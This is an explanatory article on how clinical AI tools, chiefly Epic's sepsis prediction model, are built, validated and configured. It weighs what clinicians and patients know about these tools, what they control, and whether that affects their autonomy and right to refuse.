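# Power between AI developers, clinicians and patients, and the right to refuse clinical AI tools

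## How an AI tool reaches a clinic and who is involved

Clinical AI tools are programs that take in information about a patient and return an output, such as a risk score, an alert, a reading of a scan, a suggested treatment or a draft note. Many are clinical decision support systems, which give a clinician information about a particular patient. *AB 2575* (2026), an analysis of a bill on such tools by California's Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, traces these systems back to INTERNIST-1, a 1971 program that searched for diagnoses to fit a patient's symptoms. Physicians and programmers wrote the rules of the early systems by hand. Developers now mostly fit statistical models to the records of past patients, which makes the tools harder for clinicians and patients to inspect. Doctors, nurses, lawyers and legislators disagree about how much clinicians and patients should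 know about a tool and when they may refuse it.

### From training data to the bedside

Sepsis, a reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail, is a useful example because early treatment saves lives and the early signs are easy to miss. Epic Systems, an American company that sells hospitals software for electronic health records (digital patient charts), also supplies a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) reports that, by Epic's count, 731 hospitals were using the second version of the model in August 2025.

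Epic, the developer, builds, trains and updates the tool. It started with the records of three health systems. A program can't identify sepsis directly from an old chart, so the developer needs a rule for labelling past patients. Epic chose a standard research definition, under which a patient counts as septic if organ function worsens around the time that staff order a culture and give antibiotics. A patient whose infection nobody suspected therefore does not count, and the habits of past clinicians shape what the model predicts. Training then produces a long series of small decision trees, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. The finished model uses 66 features, according to Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. These features draw on data such as age, vital signs, laboratory results,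 medications and nurses' observations. Every 15 minutes, the software computes a new score between 0 and 100 for each patient. A score of 60 means a higher risk than a score of 50, but it does not mean a 60% chance of sepsis.

The deployer is the hospital, clinic or insurer that buys a tool, configures it and puts it to use, and its role can be large. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, describe how the work was divided at Mass General Brigham, a Boston-based hospital group. Epic, the developer, fixed the model's structure, inputs and training settings. The hospitals' own staff matched each input to its equivalent in their records and retrained the model on about 250,000 of their own patient visits. They then tested it for more than five months, storing the scores without showing them to clinicians. Independent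 evaluations had found the model's first version poor. The second version, used in this test, did better than those earlier results but would still have raised many false alarms. Epic makes the full details of its development strategy available to its customers, a group that does not include patients.

The hospital also sets the threshold, the score above which the tool raises an alert, and decides who receives the alert and how long the tool waits before repeating it after someone dismisses it. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence for Early Sepsis Prediction Using Dynamic Clinical Data*, a systematic review from 2026, treats these settings as central to whether a sepsis model does any good, and finds that published research handles them inconsistently.

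*Alert to Action* (Fixler, Oliaro and colleagues, 2023) describes how Ochsner Health, a hospital system based in Louisiana, set up its alerts. Ochsner sorted Epic's scores into four bands and reserved pop-up alerts for the top two, orange for high risk and red for very high. The nurse's alert displays the patient's abnormal vital signs and laboratory values, followed by three yes-or-no questions about possible infection, further signs of infection, and organ trouble that no chronic illness explains. If the nurse answers yes to all three, a protocol allows the nurse to order a lactate test and closer monitoring. A single no silences the alert for 24 hours. Doctors get a different alert, which they can dismiss by picking a reason, such as that the patient is already receiving adequate treatment.

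The nurse and the doctor can see the alert and some of the data behind it, and they can respond to it, but they cannot change its threshold or add an input at the bedside. Ochsner involved nurses in designing the alert and revised it weekly during the pilot. Nurses are not always involved in this way. Brad Goettl, chief nursing officer of the American Nurses Enterprise, told Hagland (2026), in *Brad Goettl wants bedside nurses to help decide how hospitals use AI*, that he worries nurses are given tools they did not help develop or govern, some of which add work without solving the problem.

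When a hospital builds its own tool, the developer and deployer are the same institution, so fewer organisations are involved. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) describes COMPOSER, a sepsis model that the University of California San Diego built and installed in two of its emergency departments. Before launch, physicians reviewed the model's outputs in real time and the team adjusted the algorithm. The team has checked its accuracy every two weeks since. Nurses see the main factors behind each alert and can reply that they suspect no infection, that treatment is under way, or that they will notify a doctor at once. They chose the last reply more than half the time. The in-hospital death rate from sepsis was 1.9 percentage points lower than a statistical model had forecast. This is encouraging, but the study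 was not randomised and only one of the two departments showed a clear drop.

The score is calculated from the patient's data, but the patient sees less of it than anyone else involved. The alert appears on a staff screen, and the patient sees only the care that follows, such as a blood test, an antibiotic or an earlier visit from a doctor. If the tool misses the case, the patient sees nothing. The score may change if a patient mentions a new symptom or corrects an error in their history, but few patients would know there was a score. *Disclosure Without Control* (Ashoo, 2026) cites a Pew survey in which only 16% of US adults said their clinicians had ever used AI in their care.

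### What the accuracy figures mean

Arguments about these tools often rely on three measures. Sensitivity is the share of patients with the condition whom the tool flags. Specificity is the share of patients without the condition whom it does not flag. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged patients who have, or go on to develop, the condition. Positive predictive value matters most to a nurse responding to an alert, because it is the chance that the alert is right.

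Tuttle and colleagues tested Epic's model, without local retraining, on 31,951 hospital stays in the Boston area. Sepsis occurred in 3.3% of them. At a threshold of 25 the model had a sensitivity of 62% and a specificity of 87.6%. Scaled to 1,000 stays, the results come out roughly like this:

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 20 | 120 | 140 |
| No alert | 13 | 847 | 860 |
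| Total | 33 | 967 | 1,000 |

Only 20 of the 140 alerts are right, a positive predictive value of about 14.5%, or six false alarms for each true one. Patients without sepsis outnumber those with it by 29 to 1, so false alerts outnumber true ones even though the specificity seems high. If sepsis occurred in 10% of stays and sensitivity and specificity stayed the same, the positive predictive value would rise to about 36%. In practice, they may not stay the same. Among patients over 69 in the same data, sepsis was about twice as common as average, yet alerts were right slightly less often because specificity fell to 67.8%.

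Lowering the alert threshold catches more septic patients but adds false alarms, and raising it does the reverse. The data can show how many cases each setting misses and how many false alarms it produces, but somebody still has to decide how many needless tests and interruptions one early catch is worth. Boussina and colleagues set COMPOSER's threshold to reach 80% sensitivity. In earlier work, about one in five alerts at that level had been correct. Another hospital could reasonably choose a different threshold. A patient whose sepsis goes unflagged because their score falls just below the threshold has no part in choosing it.

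### Kinds of tool, and how close each comes to a decision

A person usually decides whether to act on a risk score or alert, but a hospital can remove that step. *Artificial intelligence (AI)-triggered rapid response notifications were associated with lower mortality* (Cheng, 2026) summarises a study by Nahass and colleagues of a system that automatically calls the rapid response team, the staff who rush to a deteriorating patient. The system's introduction was associated with more of these calls and fewer inpatient deaths.

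AI tools that read medical images are more directly involved in diagnosis. *Ethical and legal considerations influencing human involvement* (Redrup Hill, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) presents a case study of a test for Barrett's oesophagus, a change in the lining of the gullet that can precede cancer. The patient swallows a sponge on a string, which collects one to four million cells, and a semi-automated system analyses the stained slides. The 31 workshop participants, who included developers, pathologists, patient representatives and other experts, broadly agreed that such a system should move pathologists from processing slides to overseeing the system, rather than replace them. Some worried about how junior pathologists would learn once software handled the easy slides.

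Language-model assistants, programs that generate text in reply to a request, can influence a patient's care more or less directly depending on how the doctor uses them. Ashoo, a physician, contrasts a doctor who asks a general question about current treatment, without entering patient information, with one who enters a patient's history, laboratory results and imaging and asks for a list of possible diagnoses and a treatment plan. Both doctors could be using the same software.

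Ambient scribes record a consultation and draft the note. The scribe is sometimes far removed from any decision, but notes inform later ones. Goettl describes a triage tool that uses nurses' free-text notes to spot possible sepsis, so an error in a note could in principle affect a risk score. He also points out that on a children's ward the scribe has to distinguish the patient's voice from the family's.

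Insurers use coverage algorithms outside the clinic to help judge whether a treatment is medically necessary, and so whether they will pay for it. The insurer is the deployer, and the clinician and patient may never see the output. The algorithm can determine whether the patient gets the treatment even though it doesn't change the doctor's recommendation.

### How many clinicians and hospitals use them

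In the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), which drew on 1,692 US physicians in January and February 2026, 72% named at least one of 17 listed uses of AI, roughly double the 38% in 2023. The comparison is inexact because the list of uses has grown and the 2026 results include some partly completed questionnaires. The association's *AI usage among doctors doubles as confidence in technology grows* gives a higher 2026 figure, reporting that 81% of physicians "use AI in their practices", more than double the 2023 share. The survey report labels that 81% "any awareness or use", and it includes the 9% who were unsure which uses their practice offered. The 2023 questionnaire had no option for being unsure, so 72% is the fairer figure to compare with 38%.

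Physicians mostly use AI for tasks other than diagnosis. The most common use is summarizing research and standards of care, reported by 39% of physicians, followed by drafting discharge instructions, care plans or progress notes, reported by 30%. Only 17% reported using AI to assist diagnosis.

Counts of hospitals measure something different, because a hospital can run a risk score that an individual doctor never thinks of as AI. In 2024, 71% of US hospitals had predictive AI in their electronic records, according to federal data that Ashoo cites. Becker's Hospital Review's *Half of US hospitals to adopt generative AI by end of 2025* puts the figure for generative AI, the kind that writes text, at 31.5% in the same year, with another 24.7% of hospitals planning to add it within twelve months. Both figures are now two years old and probably low.

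### Autonomy and informed consent

Patient autonomy is a patient's ability to make informed decisions about their care according to their own values. A patient who agrees to a treatment without being forced may still have exercised little autonomy if they lacked the relevant facts or had no real alternative. Respect for autonomy is one of the four principles of biomedical ethics that the philosophers Tom Beauchamp and James Childress set out. The others are doing good, avoiding harm and justice, and many medical schools teach all four.

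Professional autonomy is a clinician's freedom to use their own judgement within their competence. It gives a nurse grounds to object if a hospital expects her to follow an alert she has good reason to think is wrong. Because clinicians hold this freedom for the patient's benefit, it does not entitle a doctor to ignore a reliable alert out of pride or habit.

Informed consent is the usual way to put patient autonomy into practice. The clinician explains a proposed treatment, its risks and the alternatives, including doing nothing. If the patient understands this and is free to refuse, their permission counts as informed consent. Traditionally, consent covers what the clinician will do to the patient, such as performing an operation or giving a drug. It is much less settled whether consent should also cover the software that helped the clinician choose the treatment.

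### Who is told, who may refuse, and who is answerable

Disputes about clinical AI often conflate disclosure, refusal and liability, but California's AB 2575, as amended in April 2026, treats them in separate provisions. The bill would require health facilities to tell the staff who use a tool, or the patients it may affect, about its purpose, inputs and known limits. It would forbid employers to retaliate against a worker who overrides an output, that is, rejects or changes it in a particular case. It would also stop a developer or hospital from escaping a claim by arguing that a health worker should have overridden the tool. The committee's summary of the bill lists no right for patients to refuse.

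An answer to one question does not settle the others. A hospital could tell every patient about its sepsis score but let none of them opt out. A nurse could be free to dismiss the alert and still be blamed if the patient dies. Refusal can mean a clinician overriding one alert, a clinician declining to use the tool at all, or a patient asking for care without any AI. When the American Medical Association asked physicians to rank seven kinds of regulation that would increase their trust in AI, they ranked clear liability rules first on average, and patient consent and disclosure to patients last.

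## What developers and hospitals decide before a clinician sees an output

Before a sepsis alert reaches a nurse's screen, developers and hospitals have decided what the software should predict, what score triggers an alert and who should receive it. The nurse may know little about those decisions and usually cannot change them. The lack of knowledge and the lack of control are separate disadvantages that together make up the asymmetry of power in clinical AI.

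The knowledge gap is the difference between what developers and hospitals know about a tool and what clinicians and patients can find out. It covers the training data, the results of validation (testing on patients whose records were not used in training), performance in subgroups such as older patients, and known failures. The control gap is the difference in how much each group can change what the tool does. It covers the target (the event or quantity the tool predicts), the threshold, the default settings, where the output appears in the workflow, updates, and withdrawal.

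A nurse who has read every test result still can't change the tool's threshold. The hospital can change it, but may not know how many cases the tool misses at each setting until it runs its own test.

### A relation with three parties

If a tool is designed to predict the wrong thing, it can do harm that no threshold will fix. California's Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection describes a tool that health care providers used when offering patients extra help managing their care. Optum, a subsidiary of the insurer UnitedHealth Group, had designed it to predict the cost of care instead of the need for it. Because the health system had spent less on Black patients than on white patients with the same conditions, the tool gave Black patients lower risk scores than white patients who were equally at risk. A doctor who saw one score at a time would have been unlikely to notice the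 disparity.

The developer usually picks the target, but the hospital makes many of the other choices. For the Epic sepsis model, the work divides roughly like this:

| Choice | Who makes it |
|---|---|
| What to predict | Epic |
| Whose records to train on | Epic, though a hospital can retrain version 2 on its own patients |
| Threshold | The hospital, starting from a figure Epic suggests |
| Who gets the alert, and how long it stays silent afterwards | The hospital |
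| New versions | Epic releases them, and the hospital decides when to switch |
| Switching the tool off | The hospital |

Clinicians and patients have a part in these choices only if the hospital gives them one. The hospital has less power than Epic, which it depends on for the model's design, but more than its nurses, because it controls most of what they experience. It can also be the reason a nurse knows so little, since Epic shares the details of version 2's development with the hospital, which may not pass them on to its staff.

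Public documents do not make up for this. *Institutional Approval Is Not Public Authorization* (Liu and Liu, 2026) cites a review of 1,012 AI device summaries published by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the US. The summaries averaged 3.3 out of 17 for transparency. In a separate count of 903 devices, 505 had a reported clinical performance study, and only 12 of those studies were randomised. Hospitals adopted Epic's first sepsis model without even this limited public information. According to Ethics Unwrapped, a teaching site at the University of Texas, the FDA first cleared an AI tool for detecting sepsis in 2024, and that tool came from a different company.

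### The Epic sepsis model from 2018 to 2026

Epic released version 1 of its sepsis model in 2018. Jercich reports in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that the company had developed and validated it on 405,000 patient encounters. Hundreds of hospitals adopted the model, and Epic did not charge for it.

Epic also pays hospitals to install its algorithms and make other technical upgrades, through an Honor Roll programme launched in 2017. The health news outlet STAT found in 2021 that payments had reached $1 million, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic pays hospitals that use its EHR algorithms, report finds*. To take part, a hospital had to run a sepsis prediction model, though Epic said the model could come from another company or be built in-house. The University of Michigan's *Michigan Medicine awarded $440,000 for health IT contributions* (2018)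 announced one such award, which covered many kinds of improvement. The programme continues, and Becker's Hospital Review's *87 health systems named to Epic's 2026 Honor Roll, Gold Stars* mentions a $755,000 grant to a Louisiana health system. Because of such payments, the number of hospitals using a tool is weak evidence that it works, a point that Glenn Cohen, a Harvard health law scholar, made to STAT. The payments do not show that any hospital installed a tool it thought was bad.

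#### The Michigan test

In June 2021 Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and other researchers at the University of Michigan published an independent test of version 1. They collected its scores from 38,455 stays at the university's hospitals between December 2018 and October 2019, and checked them against a definition of sepsis close to the one federal agencies use. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 stays, or 7%.

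Their main measure was the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who does not. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and 1 is perfect. Epic's information sheet gave figures of 0.76 to 0.83, but the Michigan researchers found 0.63. News reports, including one by Tech Brew (2021), wrongly described this as the model being correct 63% of the time. By that measure, a model that never raised an alert would have scored about 93% on these stays.

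At a threshold of 6, the model raised alerts in 6,971 hospital stays, or 18%, but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 cases of sepsis. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* reports that Singh blamed how Epic defined sepsis when developing the model. Epic had identified past cases from billing codes, which hospitals apply inconsistently, and had dated the onset of sepsis to when a clinician intervened, such as by ordering antibiotics. The model was therefore predicting sepsis that clinicians had recognised, at about the time they recognised it, although a warning would have helped most in the cases they overlooked.

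#### Epic's reply

Epic told Jercich that the researchers had used a "hypothetical" configuration. It said their threshold would suit a rapid response team that wants to check many patients, while ward doctors and nurses should have a higher one. It also said that hospitals needed to tune the model before using it and that customers had "complete transparency" into how it worked. In correspondence quoted in Pew Charitable Trusts' *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Health Care*, Epic added that the researchers had defined sepsis differently and had failed to acknowledge two earlier studies of the model.

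The point about definitions has some force. Singh himself said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, and that the two sides disagreed about what counts as sepsis and when it begins. The objection to the threshold is weaker. The AUC is calculated across all possible thresholds, so choosing another one cannot improve it. A higher threshold would have reduced false alarms but probably missed even more septic patients. The threshold used was also realistic. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, report that Epic recommended a threshold between 5 and 8, and that a hospital operations committee at Michigan had chosen 6 for its alerts.

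Epic and the researchers also drew opposite conclusions from the same number. The model had flagged 183 septic patients who did not receive antibiotics in time. Epic described them as people whom staff might otherwise have missed, while the researchers saw them as only 7% of the patients with sepsis. Staff would have had to respond to about 38 alerts for each of the 183, which a hospital might or might not think worthwhile.

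Epic also told Becker's that one health system had seen a 22% fall in sepsis deaths after adopting the model, and Epic (2021) publicised an independent study that found patients received antibiotics faster and had better outcomes. Reported falls in mortality can be misleading. Dutta and colleagues discuss a before-and-after study of version 1 in which the odds of dying from sepsis in hospital fell by 44%. They point out that staff who are on the alert for sepsis may record more mild cases, which lowers the death rate among recorded cases even if no lives are saved.

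#### Later tests of version 1

Kamran and colleagues asked how much the model added to what doctors already knew. In 85% of the sepsis cases they studied, staff had ordered a relevant test or treatment before the patient met the formal criteria for sepsis. The model's AUC was 0.87 when the researchers counted every score up to discharge, 0.62 when they counted only scores from before the criteria were met, and 0.47, no better than chance, when they counted only scores from before the first relevant order. All three figures are for the same model, so a clinician who reads an AUC in a brochure needs to know which scores were used to calculate it.

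Performance also varied between hospitals. A study of nine hospitals, summarised in the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, found that version 1 did worse where sepsis, multiple illnesses and cancer were more common. Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024), in *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, tested the model on 145,885 visits to two public emergency departments in Houston. It caught 14.7% of cases within six hours of an alert, and the median warning time was zero minutes. Most patients there were Hispanic or Black, and the researchers suspect that this population differed from the one Epic had used. That may well partly explain the results, but they did not compare accuracy between groups. The Houston hospitals had switched the model on in December 2022, a year and a half after the Michigan study appeared.

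#### Version 2

Epic had released a replacement the month before. STAT's *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms* reported from company documents that Epic now recommended training the model on a hospital's own data before clinical use and was adopting a more widely accepted definition of when sepsis begins. Ethics Unwrapped quotes the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who saw this as a retreat from years of selling a "plug-and-play" product. Epic had said in 2021 that hospitals must tune the model, but that meant choosing a threshold, which is much less work than retraining.

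Version 2 is clearly better than version 1. In their 2026 study of four health systems, Wong and colleagues ran both versions on the same patients. Version 2 had an AUC between 0.82 and 0.92, depending on the site, against 0.65 to 0.84 for version 1. With the threshold set to catch 60% of cases, between 13% and 26% of version 2's alerts were correct, about twice the share for version 1. Version 2 also seems to do more than repeat what doctors have already noticed. Dutta and colleagues found that its AUC changed little when they counted only scores from before staff ordered antibiotics or blood cultures, though it fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when they counted only scores from before the first lactate test. Neither study measured whether patients did better.

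Some of the model's weaknesses would be hard for a nurse to discover. Scores in the first hour are unreliable if the patient has no blood count yet, and Epic advises hospitals to disregard them. At Michigan, 30% of patients with sepsis met the criteria in that first hour without a blood count, so the model gave no usable warning for them. A nurse who sees no alert in that hour could easily be reassured by its absence.

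Silencing repeat alerts is another setting with hidden effects. Wong and colleagues recommend it to reduce interruptions. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated an eight-hour silence after each alert, the AUC, measured score by score, dropped from 0.62 to 0.53. This is probably because a false alarm early in a stay suppresses the alert that would have come just before sepsis began. Their test covered one hospital group and used the model without local retraining, so the effect may be smaller elsewhere.

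### What a threshold costs, and who decides

The Michigan figures show how much work a threshold can create. The model caught 33% of sepsis cases, so if 70 of 1,000 hospital patients developed sepsis, it would flag 23 and miss 47. It also raised false alerts for 6,128 of the 35,903 patients without sepsis, or 17% (a specificity of 83%). At that rate, it would falsely flag 158 of the other 930 patients. Staff would have to assess 181 people to find 23 with sepsis, or about eight for each case.

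Dutta and colleagues give results for version 2 at more than one threshold in the same set of patients, which makes the trade-off easier to see. Per 1,000 visits, 29 of them with sepsis, their figures come to roughly this:

| | Threshold of 9 | Higher threshold, set to catch 60% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Sepsis cases flagged | 24 | 17 |
| Sepsis cases missed | 5 | 12 |
| False alerts | 188 | 70 |

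The lower threshold catches seven more patients and produces 118 more false alerts. If a nurse needs ten minutes to check each alert, the extra false alerts take almost 20 hours of nursing time, or nearly three hours for each additional patient found. The lower threshold is better only if the benefit of catching one case early is more than about 17 times (118 ÷ 7) the harm of one false alert, including the time it takes away from other patients and any unnecessary antibiotics.

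Whether it is worth that many is a value judgement that depends partly on how many nurses are on the ward and what they would otherwise be doing. Kamran and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that a sensible balance might need 60% of alerts to be right. Version 2 never got above 50% at Mass General Brigham, even at thresholds few patients reached.

A hospital also cannot copy a setting from elsewhere. In the four health systems that Wong and colleagues studied, the score threshold that caught 60% of cases ranged from 14 at Michigan to 37 at Emory. Epic suggests starting evaluations of version 2 at 25, which would have caught fewer than 60% of cases at Michigan and more than 60% at Emory.

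It makes sense for a hospital to set one threshold centrally, because a nurse choosing her own would have less data, and patients on neighbouring wards would get different care for no good reason. But often nobody has to defend the choice. Liu and Liu call this an "unclaimed decision", a consequential choice about purpose, threshold, population or priority that no one clearly takes responsibility for justifying in public. Epic can say that thresholds are up to the hospital, and the hospital can say that it followed Epic's recommendation.

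### What contracts and federal rules let people say

Much of the evidence about version 1 comes from staff at customer hospitals who tested it and published their findings. STAT reported in 2021 that researchers at hospitals using Epic could examine its algorithms but could not disclose proprietary information, and might worry that publishing bad results would complicate their employer's relationship with the company. HealthDay's *Clinical Benefit of Epic Sepsis Model in Question* (2021) quotes the Michigan team's complaint about "confidential, non-peer-reviewed model performance documents".

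Many contracts for electronic record systems used to contain confidentiality and intellectual property clauses that discouraged customers from sharing screenshots, descriptions of faults or test results. Congress restricted such clauses in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, and a federal rule issued in 2020 set out the details. A developer that wants federal certification for its record software may not stop people from communicating about the software's usability, security or exchange of data with other systems, about users' experience of it or how they have used it, or about the company's business practices. Users may share screenshots, although the developer can forbid them to alter the images or to share more than they need to make their point. The developer may not place any restriction on reporting hazards to government agencies, accrediting bodies or patient safety organisations.

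Epic's contract should therefore not stop a nurse at a hospital that uses Epic from publicly describing a run of false sepsis alerts. Her employer's confidentiality policy might still stop her, because the rule binds developers and not hospitals. Developers may also keep secret the parts of their software that users do not see, which could include the formula behind a score. A start-up that sells a stand-alone model and has no certified product may fall outside the rule altogether. Permission to speak is also of limited use to people who have been told nothing about a tool, and separate rules cover what documentation must come with it. Indemnity clauses, which decide who pays after a lawsuit, are a separate issue.

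### Testing, choosing and switching off a tool

Local validation does the most to narrow the knowledge gap. The hospital runs the tool without showing clinicians its alerts, as Mass General Brigham did with version 2, and checks how each threshold would have performed on its own patients. This is best done before launch, because clinicians who respond to alerts order more cultures and antibiotics. Those orders are part of the definition of sepsis, so the tool can appear more accurate than it is.

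Even a careful test involves choices that affect its result. When Dutta and colleagues applied three standard definitions of sepsis to the same patients, the share of correct alerts was 11.4%, 6.8% or 5.9%, depending on the definition. A hospital could truthfully report only the highest figure, but this would give its nurses too favorable a view of the alerts.

Wong and colleagues observe that hospitals commonly install sepsis prediction tools without testing them internally, and cite a national survey analysed by Nong, Adler-Milstein and others. In that 2023 survey, 61% of the American hospitals that used predictive models had checked their accuracy on local data, and 44% had checked for bias. Hospitals with higher operating margins were more likely to have run these checks. The work takes time and specialist staff. Some hospitals told STAT that version 1 did help patients after they had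 spent at least a year refining it. Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* notes that drugs have a single gatekeeper, while hospitals must often validate AI tools on their own.

Giving clinicians a say in which tools the hospital buys narrows the control gap, at least for those who take part. It is hard to tell how often this happens. Nigam Shah, chief data scientist at Stanford Health Care, told Scientific American that institutions fail to consult nurses "all the time". He had staffed his own data science team with doctors and no nurses until Stanford's chief nursing officer objected. At Mount Sinai in New York, a wound-care nurse proposed a tool that predicts which patients will develop bedsores, and she now trains colleagues to use it. The hospital reports that many staff have adopted it, which suggests that it is useful on the ward but doesn't show that it is accurate. Liu and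 Liu warn that clinicians and patients often join late or only as advisers, after the tool's purpose and trade-offs are fixed.

In 2023, UC Davis Health in California began using the BioButton, a sensor worn on the chest, in its bone marrow transplant unit. Melissa Beebe, a nurse there, used a provision in her union's contract to request a discussion before the launch. She asked how the device would work on different body types and how quickly nurses had to respond to its alerts, and says she got few clear answers. Managers suggested it could help detect strokes caused by bleeding. Beebe pointed out that the vital signs it tracked change late in such a stroke, after symptoms like slurred speech. UC Davis dropped the device after about a year because its alerts offered no clear advantage over existing monitoring. Beebe says nurses had been detecting the sickest patients sooner than the sensor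 did.

UC Davis was able to stop using the device because it had piloted it alongside its usual monitors. A tool that staff have come to rely on is harder to withdraw. Some hospitals turned off version 1 of Epic's model, according to STAT's *In the battle of sepsis algorithms, performance alone doesn't predict victory*. But more than 100 organisations were still using it in August 2025, almost three years after its replacement came out. Wong and colleagues could not test both versions silently because their four health systems depended on the alerts for patient care.

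When a hospital buys a tool, it can secure the right to switch the tool off and decide in advance what would lead it to do so. Liu and Liu propose a review trigger, fixed before launch, that a named person outside the team running the tool can invoke. That person could be a ward sister or a patient representative. The trigger might be a month in which fewer than one alert in ten was right. Liu and Liu say the proposal still needs evaluation. It would let clinicians make the hospital reconsider a tool without first persuading the people who installed it, which they can rarely do now.

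## When reliance on a tool erodes a clinician's or patient's autonomy

A nurse who cannot see how a sepsis score works and cannot change its threshold is at a disadvantage, but it doesn't follow that she has lost any autonomy. She relies on blood analysers and antibiotics on much the same terms. Critics of clinical AI need an argument that leads from the gaps in knowledge and control to a loss of autonomy. It usually runs like this:

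1. Clinicians and patients cannot inspect how the tool reaches its output.
2. They therefore depend on people who can, mainly the developer and the hospital.
3. Because of this dependence, the choices of those people decide what care the patient gets.
4. So the tool erodes the autonomy of clinicians and patients.

### Testing the premises

Clinicians mostly cannot inspect these tools. Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, take three reasons from Jenna Burrell's work. A company may keep its algorithm secret, the user may lack the technical training to understand it, or the model may be too complex for anyone to follow. Disclosure would deal with secrecy and training would help the user, but neither would make a very complex model easy to follow. Some developers add a second program that produces an explanation, such as a heat map over the suspicious part of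 a scan. Durán and Jongsma object that the doctor must then trust the second program, whose workings are just as obscure.

If nobody can follow the model's calculations, the developer can't explain them to clinicians. But the developer knows the training data and test results, and can change the model. Clinicians therefore still depend on the developer, but for that information and those changes rather than for an explanation of the calculations.

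A doctor at the bedside has information that an AI tool lacks, such as how ill the patient looks, but she relies on the tool more if she is rushed or out of practice. Holm, in *AI in medicine*, counts over-reliance and loss of skill among the threats to patient autonomy, because they make the doctor's contribution to a shared decision less reliable. Tambone, Campanozzi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Automation*, argue that human oversight of a tool means little unless the person overseeing it has the competence and independence to judge its output.

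Bjerring and Busch argue in *Artificial intelligence and patient-centered decision making* that if AI becomes more accurate and knowledgeable than practitioners, practitioners will have a prima facie obligation (one that other considerations can outweigh) to align their verdicts with it. They also worry that a doctor who does so will neglect the patient's perspective. Their argument for this obligation is most persuasive for questions of fact, such as whether a scan shows a clot. Being more accurate about clots would not give a tool any authority over how much risk a patient should accept.

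Whether developers' and hospitals' choices decide a patient's care depends on what happens between the tool's output and the treatment. A doctor who reads a recommendation, disagrees and prescribes something else has made the decision herself. Developers and hospitals have more influence over what clinicians never see, such as a sepsis alert that doesn't appear, because clinicians have no chance to disagree with it.

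The last step of the argument is the weakest, because people often let others decide things without losing any autonomy. A patient who lets her surgeon choose the stitches has handed over a decision she doesn't care about. Holm distinguishes liberty, the set of options open to a person, from autonomy, the freedom to choose among them. A tool can remove an option from view, or leave every option in place and make the choice less well informed. Dependence alone doesn't imply either effect. The conclusion follows only if the developer or hospital has settled something that the patient or clinician should settle, or if nobody can hold it to account for its choices.

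### Whether tested reliability is enough

The main objection to the argument is that medicine has never required clinicians to understand everything they use. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and researchers still don't fully understand how lithium steadies a patient's mood. Few doctors could explain in detail how an MRI scanner builds an image. Clinicians' own judgement can be just as opaque, as when an experienced nurse senses that a patient is getting worse but cannot say why.

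Explanations can also mislead. Surgeons performed radical mastectomies for most of the twentieth century on the plausible theory that removing more tissue would stop breast cancer from returning. Trials eventually showed that less drastic surgery worked as well. On this view, careful testing protects patients better than a convincing explanation of how a treatment or tool works, and a hospital that chooses an explainable tool over a more accurate one may miss more disease.

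Durán and Jongsma support the objection with a theory they call computational reliabilism. It holds that a doctor is justified in believing a program's result if the program is a process that gives trustworthy results most of the time. Four kinds of evidence can show this:

- Developers compare the program's results with known solutions and with real-world data.
- They check that the results reflect the core features of the model and are not a product of its simplifications.
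- The methods behind the program have a record of success or failure elsewhere.
- Experts in the field judge the program and its results to be sound.

Durán and Jongsma imagine a program that calculates chemotherapy doses. A doctor who knows that the program has passed tests can trust the dose without knowing how the program calculated it, just as a doctor can trust a laboratory.

The objection succeeds against the view that opacity alone erodes autonomy, but it requires that somebody has tested the tool, and many hospitals have not checked theirs on local data. A reliable tool can also become unreliable. *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms* (Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues, 2021) describes a cancer algorithm that learns to associate living near a toxic factory with severe disease. If the factory closes five years later and the extra risk disappears, the algorithm may overestimate the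 severity of cancer in patients from that area, and some may have surgery they don't need. This would be hard to notice, because once a tumour has been removed, no one can find out whether it would have stayed harmless. Véliz and colleagues argue that only randomised trials would reveal this kind of overtreatment. They add that many algorithms, unlike aspirin, change over the years as they take in new data.

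More importantly, Durán and Jongsma themselves hold that an algorithm's reliability justifies a doctor in believing its result but does not settle what she should do about it. Their example is an algorithm that detects a raised risk of sepsis in a premature baby. One doctor gives antibiotics at once to prevent an infection, while another waits for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects and the baby may never become infected. Both accept the algorithm's result and believe they are putting safety first.

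Véliz and colleagues argue that an opaque tool that recommends chemotherapy may have judgements about pain or longevity built into it that neither the doctor nor the patient can check. Durán and Jongsma argue that the real problem is lack of choice, and that a patient who sees several treatments with their risks can choose among them even if nobody can explain the algorithm. Which side is right depends on the tool. If its designers chose to rank treatments by survival, they can easily disclose that. But a model trained on past doctors' prescriptions may have absorbed their preferences, and perhaps nobody can say what those were. Showing the patient more options only partly solves the problem if the same preferences determined which options were listed.

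### Rankings that contain a value judgement

The best-known version of this dispute is about Watson for Oncology, an IBM system that sorted cancer treatments into "recommended", "for consideration" and "not recommended". It drew on national guidelines and the expertise of Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York.

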